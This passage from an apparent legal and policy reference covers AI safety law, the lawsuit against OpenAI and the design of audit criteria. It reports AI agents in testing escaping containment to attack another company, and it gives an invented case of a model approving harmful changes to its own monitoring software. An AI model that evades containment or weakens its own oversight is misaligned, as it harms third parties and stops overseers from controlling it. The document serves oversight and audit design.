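OpenAI's best counterargument is that California considered a duty of care for frontier AI and decided against it. In 2024, the Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and a year later the state enacted SB 53, which concentrates on transparency. But a veto leaves existing law as it was, and the duty of care in negligence law is much older than either bill. The history is a good reason not to read a general duty of care into SB 53 itself, but it does not cancel duties that SB 53 expressly leaves in place.

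### OpenAI's proposal to amend SB 53

In August 2026, OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal to require "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents. OpenAI used the term for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, which closely matches the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development to stop models from getting around internal controls.

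The proposal is good evidence that OpenAI saw a gap in SB 53, since a company would have little reason to ask for a duty it thought the law already stated clearly. But it does not prove that the gap existed. OpenAI has no authority to interpret the statute, and it stood to benefit from a gap, because if SB 53 did not require monitoring in July, OpenAI had not broken it by failing to monitor. People also propose amendments to clarify an existing duty, or to hold competitors to a precaution they already take. And if the Legislature deliberately left such measures to each developer's framework, the omission was not a gap.

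The proposal also does not show that OpenAI was negligent. California's rules of evidence prevent plaintiffs from using safety improvements made after an accident to prove negligence, partly so that companies are not afraid to make them. A similar concern applies to a public call for a new law, although it is not quite the same as an improvement. If courts treated every such proposal as an admission of negligence, developers would stop pointing out weaknesses in the law.

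Even if SB 53 has a gap, general law may already have required the monitoring. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) describes Bonta's suit as an attempt to force OpenAI to implement monitoring systems and secure test environments. OpenAI had asked the Legislature to require much of the same from everyone.

### Whether an industry-wide problem is a defence

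OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. Anthropic's models have also broken into outside organisations during tests.

*The T.J. Hooper* is a strong answer if OpenAI means that it did no worse than its competitors, but OpenAI's argument is more persuasive if it means that nobody knew how to prevent such incidents. Whether anyone knew how depends on the precaution. Making models reliably follow instructions is an unsolved problem throughout the industry, but noticing within hours that hundreds of agents are attacking another company does not require solving it. Pusateri's phrase "misaligned model activity" emphasises the models' behaviour, while Bonta's complaint emphasises weak containment and monitoring. A court would have to decide which of these failures allowed the attack.

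A court order against OpenAI would also raise a question of fairness, because it would not bind competitors, who could keep testing more cheaply in the meantime. Prosecutors may usually choose whom to sue first, and Bonta's office has said it is monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

Four non-profit groups have tried to avoid this problem by suing privately. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) for the groups names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Under this law, private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. Staff time that a campaigning organisation spends countering the practice can count as such a loss, but the groups would still have to connect their costs to each company's conduct.

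### Late, uneven and vague

General law has weaknesses that a good safety standard would avoid. Courts mostly act after someone is harmed. Bonta sued four months after the Hugging Face attack, and a final judgment could take years, during which OpenAI may replace its models several times. A judge can order changes sooner, but would have to specify what counts as adequate monitoring and supervise a company whose systems the court barely understands.

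The threat of liability can make developers more careful, but it works poorly for the largest harms because a company has less financial reason to prevent damage beyond what it could pay for. Platkin LLP quotes a registration statement in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Critics also worry that different juries would reach different verdicts on the same conduct. This is a real problem for negligence claims like the supplier's, but it matters less in Bonta's case because the California Supreme Court held in 2020 that a judge decides government claims for penalties and injunctions under the Unfair Competition Law. States still differ, so a developer that operates across the country may have to plan for the strictest court. Florida had sued both OpenAI and its chief executive personally in June over the risks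 of ChatGPT, and PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure.

The objection that broad claims give little notice is stronger against some parts of the suit than others. The California Attorney General's Office warned AI companies in 2025 that they had to comply with existing law, and its *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies* mentions two legal advisories from that year. A developer can learn from such a general warning that unfair practices are illegal, but not how closely it must watch a model during a test. OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which Bonta traces back nearly a decade, show that it knew about the danger, though they don't show that it knew which precautions a court would demand.

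The deception claim raises little problem of fair notice, because a company knows what it has told the public and can check whether it is true. If the state proves its allegations, a court could therefore reasonably penalise OpenAI for false assurances about its tests, and use the unfairness and nuisance claims mainly to order better containment and monitoring in future.

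## How an evaluator records and reports a gap

Evaluators cannot create duties, and they usually have to report on a developer long before any court rules. When a standard is silent, they can still establish what happened, interpret the text, estimate how serious the risk is and recommend precautions. Others have to decide whether the developer must take those precautions and how much risk is acceptable.

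### Criteria fixed in advance

An audit compares what a company did with a set of criteria. ISAE 3000, the main international standard for audits of anything other than past financial results, allows auditors to take on the work only if the criteria are suitable and the report's readers can find out what they are. Suitable criteria are:

- relevant, so that the conclusions help readers make decisions;
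- complete, so that they omit nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions;
- reliable, so that different auditors would reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances;
- neutral, meaning free from bias;
- understandable to the people who will read the report.

Safety frameworks often fall short as audit criteria. A promise to use "appropriate" safeguards is not a reliable criterion, because two auditors could easily disagree about what is appropriate. A framework that ignores a major risk is incomplete, and criteria that a company wrote for its own audit may not be neutral.

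An evaluator who adds a rule to fill a gap in a framework can mislead people who read the audit. In the invented case, the evaluator might report that the company "breached its duty to isolate test machines", although its framework contained no such duty. An insurer or attorney general would then believe that the company had broken a promise. The verdict would also depend on which evaluator did the audit. A company that can fail under rules it has never seen has a good reason to show evaluators as little as possible.

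Ignoring the risk is just as bad. Suppose the company's test machines can reach a hospital supplier's network, but the evaluator checks the framework's forty commitments and reports only that the company kept them all. Each statement in the report is true, but readers will infer that the evaluator found nothing seriously wrong.

ISAE 3000 lets auditors add an "other matter" paragraph about something that lies outside the information they audited but that readers need to know to understand the report. The auditors must make clear that it doesn't change their conclusion. An evaluator can use such a paragraph to warn readers about the test machines without alleging a breach.

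### Four answers instead of two

Measure 1.3 of the Code of Practice, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to assess both their adherence to their own framework and the framework's adequacy, which are separate questions that the evaluator also has to answer. For adherence, they record each departure from the framework and the reasons for it, and if further departures are a risk, they plan how to prevent them. For adequacy, they assess whether the framework's measures are appropriate for the risks, given how they develop and use their models now and expect to over the next 12 months.

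Signatories must review their frameworks at least once a year after releasing a model, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined a framework's adequacy or their adherence to it. A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model may be such a ground, even if the model belongs to another developer.

Measure 1.3 describes a self-assessment, but an outside evaluator can use the same division. The evaluator needs more answers than "yes" and "no" when judging adherence. The table shows four possible answers for an invented framework that requires a safety review before staff use a model "extensively".

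| Answer | When to give it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Met | The evidence shows that the developer did what the clause requires | The company reviewed the model a week before giving it to all 4,000 staff |
| Not met | The evidence shows that it did not | All 4,000 staff used the model for a month before the review |
| Ambiguous | The clause addresses the case, but more than one reading remains | Forty engineers used the model every day for two weeks before the review |
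| Not addressed | No fair reading of the text covers the case | A contractor used the model on its own machines, and the framework covers only staff |

Evaluators should work through the test for silence described earlier before giving either of the last two answers. If they find evidence that the authors left the case out on purpose, they should report it, because a deliberate exclusion calls for a different response from a gap. Often there will be no such evidence. Stelling and colleagues examined twelve companies' frameworks, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they had excluded particular risks.

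Missing evidence is different from unclear wording. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the better reading was that OpenAI's framework covered the case, but the published evidence did not establish whether OpenAI had complied. In such a case, an evaluator should leave the verdict open and list the missing records. Calling the clause ambiguous would be wrong, and it would let a developer soften a likely "not met" verdict by withholding documents.

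The evaluator then assesses adequacy separately, because a developer can meet a clause that is far too weak, and a case the framework doesn't address may be too trivial to need a rule.

### What to record

For an ambiguous or unaddressed case, the evaluator should record six things:

1. The facts, including how many people or systems the practice exposes to risk and any test results.
2. The readings considered, with the reasons for and against each. If two remain, the evaluator should report what the verdict would be under both.
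3. The nearest rule in the framework, and whether the reason for it applies to the new case.
4. The severity of the possible harm and its probability, or a statement that nobody knows the probability.
5. Interim advice, meaning what the developer should do until someone decides the question.
6. Who should decide it.

The last item depends on where the gap is. The developer can amend its own framework, so a gap there should normally go to the board or the committee that oversees safety. Only a regulator or court can settle what a statute requires. If the harm could happen soon, the evaluator should immediately tell the people who can prevent it, without waiting for the final report. Evaluators usually sign confidentiality agreements, so the contract should explicitly allow this disclosure.

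Here is an invented finding about Heron, a model that a company uses only internally.

| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Answer | Not addressed |
| Facts | In six weeks, Heron approved 5,200 changes to the company's code without human review. Of these, 310 altered the software that monitors Heron. The evaluator proposed 200 harmful changes to a copy of that software, and Heron approved 18 of them (9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 14%). Engineers shown the same changes approved 4 (2%). |
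| Readings considered | Section 5.3 requires an engineer to approve changes to "public products". The glossary defines these as software that customers can use, which excludes the monitoring software. Neither the change log nor the committee's minutes suggest that the authors considered this case. |
| Nearest rule | Section 5.3. Its stated reason is that a model may miss serious errors in code, and this applies equally to monitoring software. |
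| Severity | High, because weaker monitoring could hide other failures. The probability is unknown. The test measured how often Heron misses a harmful change, not how often anyone proposes one. |
| Interim advice | An engineer should approve every change to the monitoring software, which would mean about ten approvals per working day. |
| Who should decide | The board's safety committee should decide whether to extend section 5.3. Whether the framework describes internal risks fully enough for SB 53 is a question for the attorney general. |

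The share of real changes to the monitoring software that were harmful is unknown, and it matters a lot. If it was 1 in 100, and Heron missed harmful changes as often as in the test, there would be about a 24% chance that Heron approved at least one in the six weeks. If it was 1 in 1,000, the chance would be about 3%. The evaluator can report both figures but should leave the committee to decide whether either is acceptable.

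### Conformity audits and risk assessments

The wording of the finding depends on what the client hired the evaluator to do. In a conformity audit, the evaluator judges whether the company met its criteria. In a risk assessment, the evaluator judges how dangerous its practices are, and the framework is only one of the safeguards to consider.

| | Conformity audit | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
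| Conclusion | "The framework does not address this practice, so the evaluator reaches no conclusion on adherence." | "Heron's approval of changes to its own monitoring creates a serious risk that existing safeguards do not control." |
| The framework | "This matter does not affect the conclusions on other commitments." | "The framework is inadequate for this risk." |
| Next step | "The safety committee should decide whether section 5.3 ought to cover this practice." | "An engineer should approve every such change from today." |

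Neither version should describe the practice as a breach or as compliant. The conformity audit should also state that the company's framework neither permits nor prohibits the practice. Otherwise, readers may decide for themselves whether silence means permission, as two judges did in 1996 when the International Court of Justice declined to settle whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons if its survival were at stake.

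A company could hire an evaluator for a conformity audit and then advertise the result as proof that its models are safe. The report's title and first paragraph should therefore make clear what kind of work the evaluator did.

### A proposal for auditing frontier developers

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed proposal for such audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They recommend that auditors both verify a company's claims and evaluate its practices against its own policies, the applicable regulations and the industry's best practices. Under this proposal, a practice that the company's framework doesn't address could still fall short of a regulation or best practice. The auditor would have to report which one, because departing from best practice is not the same as breaking a commitment.

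They also want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria instead of only checking methods the company selected. Auditors can do this and still fix the criteria in advance if they publish them before examining the evidence. If a new danger appears during the audit, the auditor can report it as unaddressed and add a criterion for the following year.

Such audits would cover the whole organisation, including its internal use of models, so Heron would be within their scope. Auditors would need much more access than outsiders have today. Depending on the audit, they could need to examine the model's internals, the training process, governance records and records of how the company allocates computing power, and to interview staff. This access matters when a text is silent, because the minutes of a drafting meeting may be the only evidence of whether an omission was deliberate.

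Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit justifies. AAL-1 matches current best practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. For the companies closest to the state of the art, they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal. At that level, auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

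The assurance level should affect how an evaluator words a gap. At AAL-1, the company may have a rule that it did not show the evaluator, so "we found no rule in the documents the company provided" is more accurate than "the company has no rule on this." At AAL-2, the evaluator has access to internal policies and staff, and could make the broader claim with more confidence.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend that each finding state the assumptions it depends on and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. The finding on Heron should therefore lapse if the company retrains the model or changes who approves code. Companies would get a chance to correct factual errors before publication, but not to influence the conclusions. If the standard does not address a case, a developer could point out a clause that the evaluator had missed, but could not demand that the evaluator remove the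 finding on the grounds that no clause applied.

### What Illinois and California ask auditors to judge

Illinois is the only state so far to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires annual audits starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

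The audit covers compliance with the section of the act that requires a framework. Much of that section matches SB 53, including the duty to follow the framework and the list of ten topics it must cover. The auditor has to report:

- whether the developer "substantially complied" with the section;
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations for improving compliance;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the requirements.

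The audit mainly checks conformity. If a framework omits one of the ten topics, the auditor can report a deviation from the act. But if the framework covers internal use and doesn't specify who approves changes to monitoring software, there may be no deviation to report. The recommendations the act requires also concern compliance, so they don't clearly extend to a risk that no clause covers.

The assessment of internal controls gives auditors more freedom. An auditor could write that nobody at the company is responsible for noticing uses of a model that the framework doesn't cover. Auditors could also describe the risk in a separate paragraph, because the act lists what a report must include but doesn't prohibit additions. However, the act doesn't require findings on matters outside the framework, so a developer could hire an auditor who never makes any.

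Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the act doesn't name a standard. If auditors adopt ISAE 3000 or a similar standard, they will have to consider whether a vague or incomplete framework provides suitable criteria.

California has taken a different approach with two laws enacted together on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as voluntary, and the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit.

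SB 813 defines a "covered AI audit" narrowly, as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. An unlisted danger falls outside this definition unless a state law covers it. But applicants for designation must propose their own metrics and methods for assessing risk. A designated organisation could therefore use those methods in a separate risk assessment and report dangers missing from the developer's framework.

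An earlier draft of the bill would have made the distinction explicit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 813* (2026), describes its "minimum compliance standard" for whether a system meets the law and its "advanced safety standard" for whether the system substantially exceeds it. Auditors applying the advanced standard would have considered reasonably foreseeable risks and whether the measures against them were adequate. The enacted version contains neither standard, so evaluators have to explain the difference in their own reports.

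The legislature also reduced the legal effect of a good result. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model before it injured someone. The plaintiff would have had to disprove this, even if the certifier's criteria had missed the danger that caused the injury. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. A plaintiff could also use such an audit to show that the developer knew about a danger its framework didn't address. Clear findings are therefore more useful to the public, but developers have a reason to prefer vague ones.

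The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that from 2029, auditors must register with the state before conducting covered AI audits. They must give the company a report with a signed statement that they followed the law, and anyone can report an auditor's misconduct. These rules neither require nor prohibit findings on unaddressed risks, but they could make such findings more likely because auditors may not retaliate against employees for protected whistleblowing.

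A proposal from Anthropic goes further than any of these laws. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, independent evaluators would publish a review of a developer's risk report, including whether they disagreed with its main claims about the level of risk. They would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish their concerns about the developer's conduct. Under this proposal, an evaluator could report on Heron without finding a clause that covered it.

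### Whether two evaluators would agree

The study of twelve frameworks shows how evaluators can treat silence consistently, and how much their results still depend on the method. Stelling and colleagues scored each framework against 65 criteria, giving vague promises lower scores than firm ones. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 25% for addressing it partially with little detail, 50% for addressing it moderately, and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment.

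| Company | Score | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Amazon | 18% |
| OpenAI | 33% | xAI | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | NVIDIA | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | Magic | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Naver | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Cohere | 8% |

Scoring silence as zero makes sense for a study of what companies have written, but a zero doesn't mean a company broke a commitment or lacks the practice. Anthropic's score is for a version of its policy it replaced in February 2026.

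One researcher first scored three of the four groups of criteria, and another scored the fourth, governance. Two more then reviewed every score, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. Their account of the method doesn't include the reviewers' initial rate of agreement. They acknowledge that reasonable evaluators could differ, especially over ambiguous wording, and they published the quotations and reasoning behind every score so that readers could check them.

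The choice of criteria can matter more than differences between reviewers. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, another project that scores developers, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope, because they counted only commitments in the frameworks and other assessments also counted things like published safety research.

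An evaluator who wants to measure agreement can have two people classify the same cases independently and calculate Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two evaluators each classify 100 cases, and each calls 60 met, 10 not met, 10 ambiguous and 20 not addressed. They agree on 80 cases. They would agree on 42 by chance (0.6² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.42). Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or about 0.66, which many researchers would consider substantial agreement.

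But a kappa of 0.66 can hide a serious problem. The evaluators might agree on every case that either of them called met or not met, and on ten that both called not addressed, yet never agree that a clause was ambiguous. Whenever one found a clause ambiguous, the other would have thought it did not address the case at all. Evaluators should therefore report agreement for each of the four answers separately.

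This variation would shrink if evaluators published their decisions. If an evaluator explains why a contractor's use of a model was "not addressed", the next evaluator can follow that reasoning or explain why a new case differs. Illinois may build up a public record of such decisions without intending to, because developers must publish each audit report, with appropriate redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. In the EU, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter asked the AI Office for ongoing guidance on how to comply as the technology changes. Signatories must read the chapter in line with such guidance, while an evaluator's earlier finding is only useful evidence.

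A second review also helps, particularly if the reviewer classifies the case before seeing the first evaluator's answer. A reviewer who sees that answer first may notice a careless mistake but is less likely to question the whole reading. Reviewing every case twice would be expensive, so an audit firm could reserve blind reviews for severe risks and for cases that the first evaluator called ambiguous or not addressed.

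### How payment affects the reading of silence

An evaluator who depends on the developer for income has a reason to read an unclear clause in the developer's favour. The evaluator may prefer "not addressed", which suggests no one is at fault, to "not met", which could lead to a penalty and an angry client. Choosing the milder finding doesn't require lying, because the wording may support both. Payment could also bias evaluators in the opposite direction if they hope to sell advice on filling the gaps they find.

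Illinois bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and both Illinois and SB 813 prohibit payments that depend on the result. Neither rule stops the developer from choosing the auditor or deciding whether to rehire it. If an auditor charges $2 million a year and hopes to keep a client for five years, a harsh first report puts $8 million of later fees at risk, even though the first fee is guaranteed.

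Jobs and other work create similar conflicts. Early drafts of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but according to CalMatters, the enacted law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. SaferAI, which conducted the study of twelve frameworks, had helped to write G42's, which came third. This doesn't show that the score was wrong, and readers can check it for themselves because SaferAI disclosed its involvement and published its reasoning.

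The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists randomly chose a group of factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

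The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. A pollution reading has a correct value that a second team can measure, but there may be no correct answer to whether a clause is ambiguous. Bias in interpreting a silent framework would be harder to detect than a false pollution reading, and checks for it would be harder to design.

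Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, use standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and observe waiting periods when moving between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They propose a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies. Such a body could compare how often each auditing firm answers "ambiguous" or "not addressed" and re-examine a sample of those findings. Some frameworks are vaguer than others, so a high rate would not prove bias, but it would be suspicious if other auditors gave more definite answers about the same texts.

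## Writing gap-filling rules into a standard

An evaluator who finds that a framework doesn't address a case can only report the gap, but the people drafting a standard can settle in advance who decides such cases, on what basis and by when. Drafters in other fields have tried most of the possible methods, in rules on subjects as different as nerve agents and tax deposits.

### A ban defined by purpose

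The Chemical Weapons Convention could not list chemicals that nobody had invented, and people who write AI standards face much the same problem. Article II of the treaty therefore uses a rule known as the general purpose criterion. Every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a purpose the treaty allows and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The treaty allows peaceful purposes (such as industry and medicine), protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't depend on toxicity, and law enforcement.

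Chlorine is therefore lawful at a waterworks but a chemical weapon in an artillery shell. India's authority for the treaty, NACWC, explains in *Fundamental Provisions* that the test of type and quantity makes it harder to lie about intentions. A laboratory could plausibly hold a few grams of nerve agent for testing gas masks, but not half a tonne.

The treaty's lists of chemicals, called schedules, identify which chemicals are subject to verification measures such as inspections. According to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the ban itself is meant to cover "all known and unknown, and future toxic chemicals" that no permitted purpose can justify. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the schedules but was still a banned chemical weapon. The verification measures did not cover Novichoks until states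 added them to the schedules, with effect from June 2020.

An AI standard could copy this structure. It could prohibit access to a model with advanced hacking or biological abilities except for listed purposes, and require the number of users and the safeguards to fit the purpose. A company that kept a model without safeguards for vaccine research but let 3,000 employees use it would violate the second requirement.

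A drawback of this approach is that someone has to judge purposes case by case. It also suits nerve agents better than AI models, because few people have a good reason to own a nerve agent, while almost everyone who uses a general-purpose model has a legitimate purpose. The exception for legitimate purposes would cover most of what developers do, and most disputes would be about its limits.

The treaty uses closed wording where certainty matters more. States must destroy their chemical weapons production facilities, or in exceptional cases convert them, so they need to know which plants count. The definition excludes any plant that can make less than one tonne a year of the relevant chemicals, and an operator can calculate whether a plant falls below that limit. A state could exploit the limit by building several small plants, but making weapons in them would still be illegal, because the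 exclusion narrows only the definition of a facility. A standard that used a closed list and permitted everything else would have no general ban to cover such workarounds.

The OPCW, which oversees the treaty, also uses an open list in its public explainer, *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, where the examples "include, but are not limited to" precursors, munitions and dual-use items.

### An ordered list of sources

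Accountants often have to record a transaction that no rule covers, and they can't leave it out of the accounts. The IASB's *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements*, usually called IAS 8, tells a company's managers what to do. If a specific standard applies, they must use it. Otherwise, they must develop a policy that gives readers relevant and reliable information, and they must consider two sources in this order:

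1. the requirements in other accounting standards that deal with similar and related issues;
2. the definitions and general concepts in the Conceptual Framework, a document that sets out the ideas behind the standards.

They may also look at other standard-setters' recent rules, accounting literature and accepted industry practice, as long as these don't conflict with the first two sources. So a company can't ignore a closely related rule just because its competitors do.

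Other provisions restrain managers who might choose whatever policy makes the company look best. They must treat similar transactions consistently. If the transaction is material, they must usually disclose the policy they developed, and disclosing an inappropriate policy doesn't make it acceptable. The IFRS Interpretations Committee was also asked whether a company could borrow only certain aspects of a similar standard. It answered in *Application of the IAS 8 hierarchy* (2011) that managers must use judgement in applying all the aspects relevant to the issue, which makes it harder to apply only the convenient ones.

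### A tax deposit that no standard covered

A case from January 2019 illustrates the method. A company disputed a tax and expected to win, but paid the disputed amount in advance to avoid possible penalties. The tax authority would refund the deposit if the company won and keep it as payment if the company lost. Someone asked the committee whether the company could record the deposit as an asset. For a deposit of €10 million, the answer could change that year's reported profit by €10 million.

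According to the IFRS Interpretations Committee's *IFRIC Update January 2019* (2019), the accounting standard on income tax didn't apply to the deposit because the tax was not an income tax. Another standard covered whether the company owed the tax, but not how to treat money it had already paid. The deposit therefore might not clearly fall under any standard.

The committee then looked for rules on similar issues and found none that helped decide whether the company's right was an asset. It turned to the second source, the definitions of an asset in the 2018 Conceptual Framework and its predecessor. The deposit met both definitions because the company would benefit either way, from a refund or from having already paid its bill. It made no difference whether the company had paid the deposit voluntarily.

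The committee thought, however, that the standards on monetary assets might contain similar rules for measuring and presenting the asset, and it told companies to consult them if so. It therefore used general concepts for one part of the problem and suggested an analogy for the other. It concluded that the existing texts were adequate and did not start work on a new standard.

In another case at the same meeting, the method didn't produce a single answer. Suppose a company bought a small stake in another company for €2 million, and that stake is now worth €5 million. It then pays €40 million for enough additional shares to take control. The total cost of its investment could be €42 million, using the original price of the stake, or €45 million, using its current value. The committee decided that either figure was consistent with a reasonable reading of the standards. Its members thought current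 value would be more useful to readers, but they didn't require it. Companies only had to apply their choice consistently, and disclose it if this would help readers.

When a company discloses which figure it used, readers can allow for the difference. Disclosure helps much less when two AI developers reach different conclusions about whether to isolate a dangerous test, because a hospital supplier can't adjust for the risk. A safety standard that uses an ordered list therefore needs someone who can choose between two reasonable answers.

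### Giving someone authority to decide

Under Article 1 of the *Swiss Civil Code* (1907), judges fill gaps in the law. Where the law contains a relevant provision, the court applies it according to its wording or interpretation. If there is no provision, the court applies customary law, and if there is no custom, it decides "in accordance with the rule that it would make as legislator", following established legal scholarship and case law.

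The phrase about the legislator both empowers and limits the judge. A judge who has to write a rule must be willing to apply it to the next company too, not just to an unpopular defendant. The article applies to private disputes, not criminal cases, so an AI standard that borrowed it should use it only for orders about future conduct and claims for compensation. The article also leaves the judge to find out whatever a legislature would have learned from hearings and experts, and it is no help until someone sues.

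American aviation law has a regulator fill gaps in the safety standards before anyone is hurt. If an aircraft has a new kind of feature that the standards don't adequately cover, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes "special conditions" for it. In April 2007, the FAA's *Special Conditions* proposed requirements for the high-capacity lithium-ion batteries planned for Boeing's 787. The FAA published the final version that October, more than two years before the aircraft first flew.

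The NTSB's *Boeing 787 Type Certification Special Conditions 25-359-SC*, an appendix to an investigators' report, lists the nine conditions. The first required the battery's cells to stay at safe temperatures and pressures during any foreseeable charging or discharging. The conditions replaced part of the ordinary rule on electrical equipment, but the FAA kept that rule in force for all other batteries on the aircraft. This drafting technique is useful because it limits the new rule to the feature that created the gap.

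Filling a gap early doesn't guarantee that the new rule will work. In January 2013, batteries failed on two 787s within nine days, one catching fire on a parked aircraft in Boston, and the FAA grounded the American fleet. Investigators later faulted both Boeing's design and the FAA's review. How well special conditions work depends on how well the regulator understands the new technology and checks the company's work.

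Special conditions can also become a substitute for updating the rules. The FAA's *Special Conditions* for another feature of the 787 states that it is "not a rule of general applicability". When a supplier wanted to put lithium batteries on Airbus A330s, it needed the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2009). In 2016, nine years after the first set, the agency was still writing separate conditions for non-rechargeable lithium batteries on one Boeing model (FAA, *Special Conditions*, 2016). A company that receives special conditions learns what it must do, but other companies have to infer what the agency will ask of them.

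The table compares the drafter's options, including some that earlier sections described.

| Option | Working example | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list, with the rest permitted | The one-tonne limit on chemical plants | Frequent revision | A new danger is lawful until someone adds it |
| Open list | OPCW's examples of chemical weapons | Disputes about what resembles the examples | Readers treat the examples as complete |
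| General duty | The general duty clause for American workplaces | Expert evidence in each case | Companies learn what it required only after an accident |
| Purpose clause | The ninth recital of the Code of Practice | Little to write, but much to argue about | It can't override clear wording, and it names no decision-maker |
| Analogy clause | The first source in IAS 8, or Appendix 2 of the Code | Finding the right comparison | Companies pick a convenient comparison or build a chain of small steps |
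| Ordered list of sources | IAS 8 | Trained staff and auditors | Two companies reach different, equally reasonable answers |
| Referral to an authority | Special conditions for aircraft, or the Swiss judge | Expert staff, and delay for companies | The authority is slow or misjudges the technology |
| Interim duty, then amendment | The ban on Novichoks before the schedules listed them | Precautions that may prove unnecessary | The amendment never comes |

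The options work better in combination. For instance, an ordered list limits a regulator's discretion, and the regulator can choose between answers when the list gives two. A closed list is the hardest to combine with the others because a standard that expressly permits everything it doesn't mention has no gaps to fill.

### When a precise rule is worth writing

A regulator could rely on broad duties for everything, or try to foresee every case and write a precise rule for it. Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar and economist, compared the costs in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Someone has to work out what the law requires in either case. With a precise rule, the legislature does this once, in advance. With a broad provision, companies, their lawyers and the courts do it again for each case. Precise rules therefore cost more to write and broad provisions cost more to apply, so it makes more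 sense to write a rule when the same situation arises often. (Kaplow called broad provisions "standards", but this reference calls them principles because it uses "standard" for the whole text.)

An invented example shows how this works. A principle that developers must "contain dangerous tests safely" costs $200,000 to write. Applying it costs $160,000 per test, because each one needs lawyers and security experts. A precise rule on isolating test machines costs $3 million to research and write, but only $20,000 per test to apply. The rule therefore costs $2.8 million more at the start and saves $140,000 each time, so it becomes cheaper after 20 tests:

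($3,000,000 − $200,000) / ($160,000 − $20,000) = 20

What matters is the number of cases before the rule goes out of date. If the costs are the same for three different subjects:

| Subject | Cases per year | Years before the rule is out of date | Total cases | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model's hacking ability | 40 | 1.5 | 60 | Rule |
| A model choosing the training data for its successor | 6 | 2 | 12 | Principle |
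| Testing a model on software that controls a power grid | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | Principle |

In deciding whether a precise rule is worth writing, a drafter should consider how many tests it would cover rather than how many companies. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, but a company may run the same kind of test dozens of times a year.

The calculation leaves out the cost of mistakes. If the rule requires the wrong precaution in one case in ten, and each mistake costs $500,000, the average cost of applying it rises by $50,000. The break-even point rises from 20 cases to about 31, assuming the principle causes no mistakes of its own. Hacking tests would still justify a rule. An accident could cause harm far larger than any of these sums, so a rare but catastrophic danger may warrant a precise rule even if the drafting costs alone don't justify one.

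### From principles to rules

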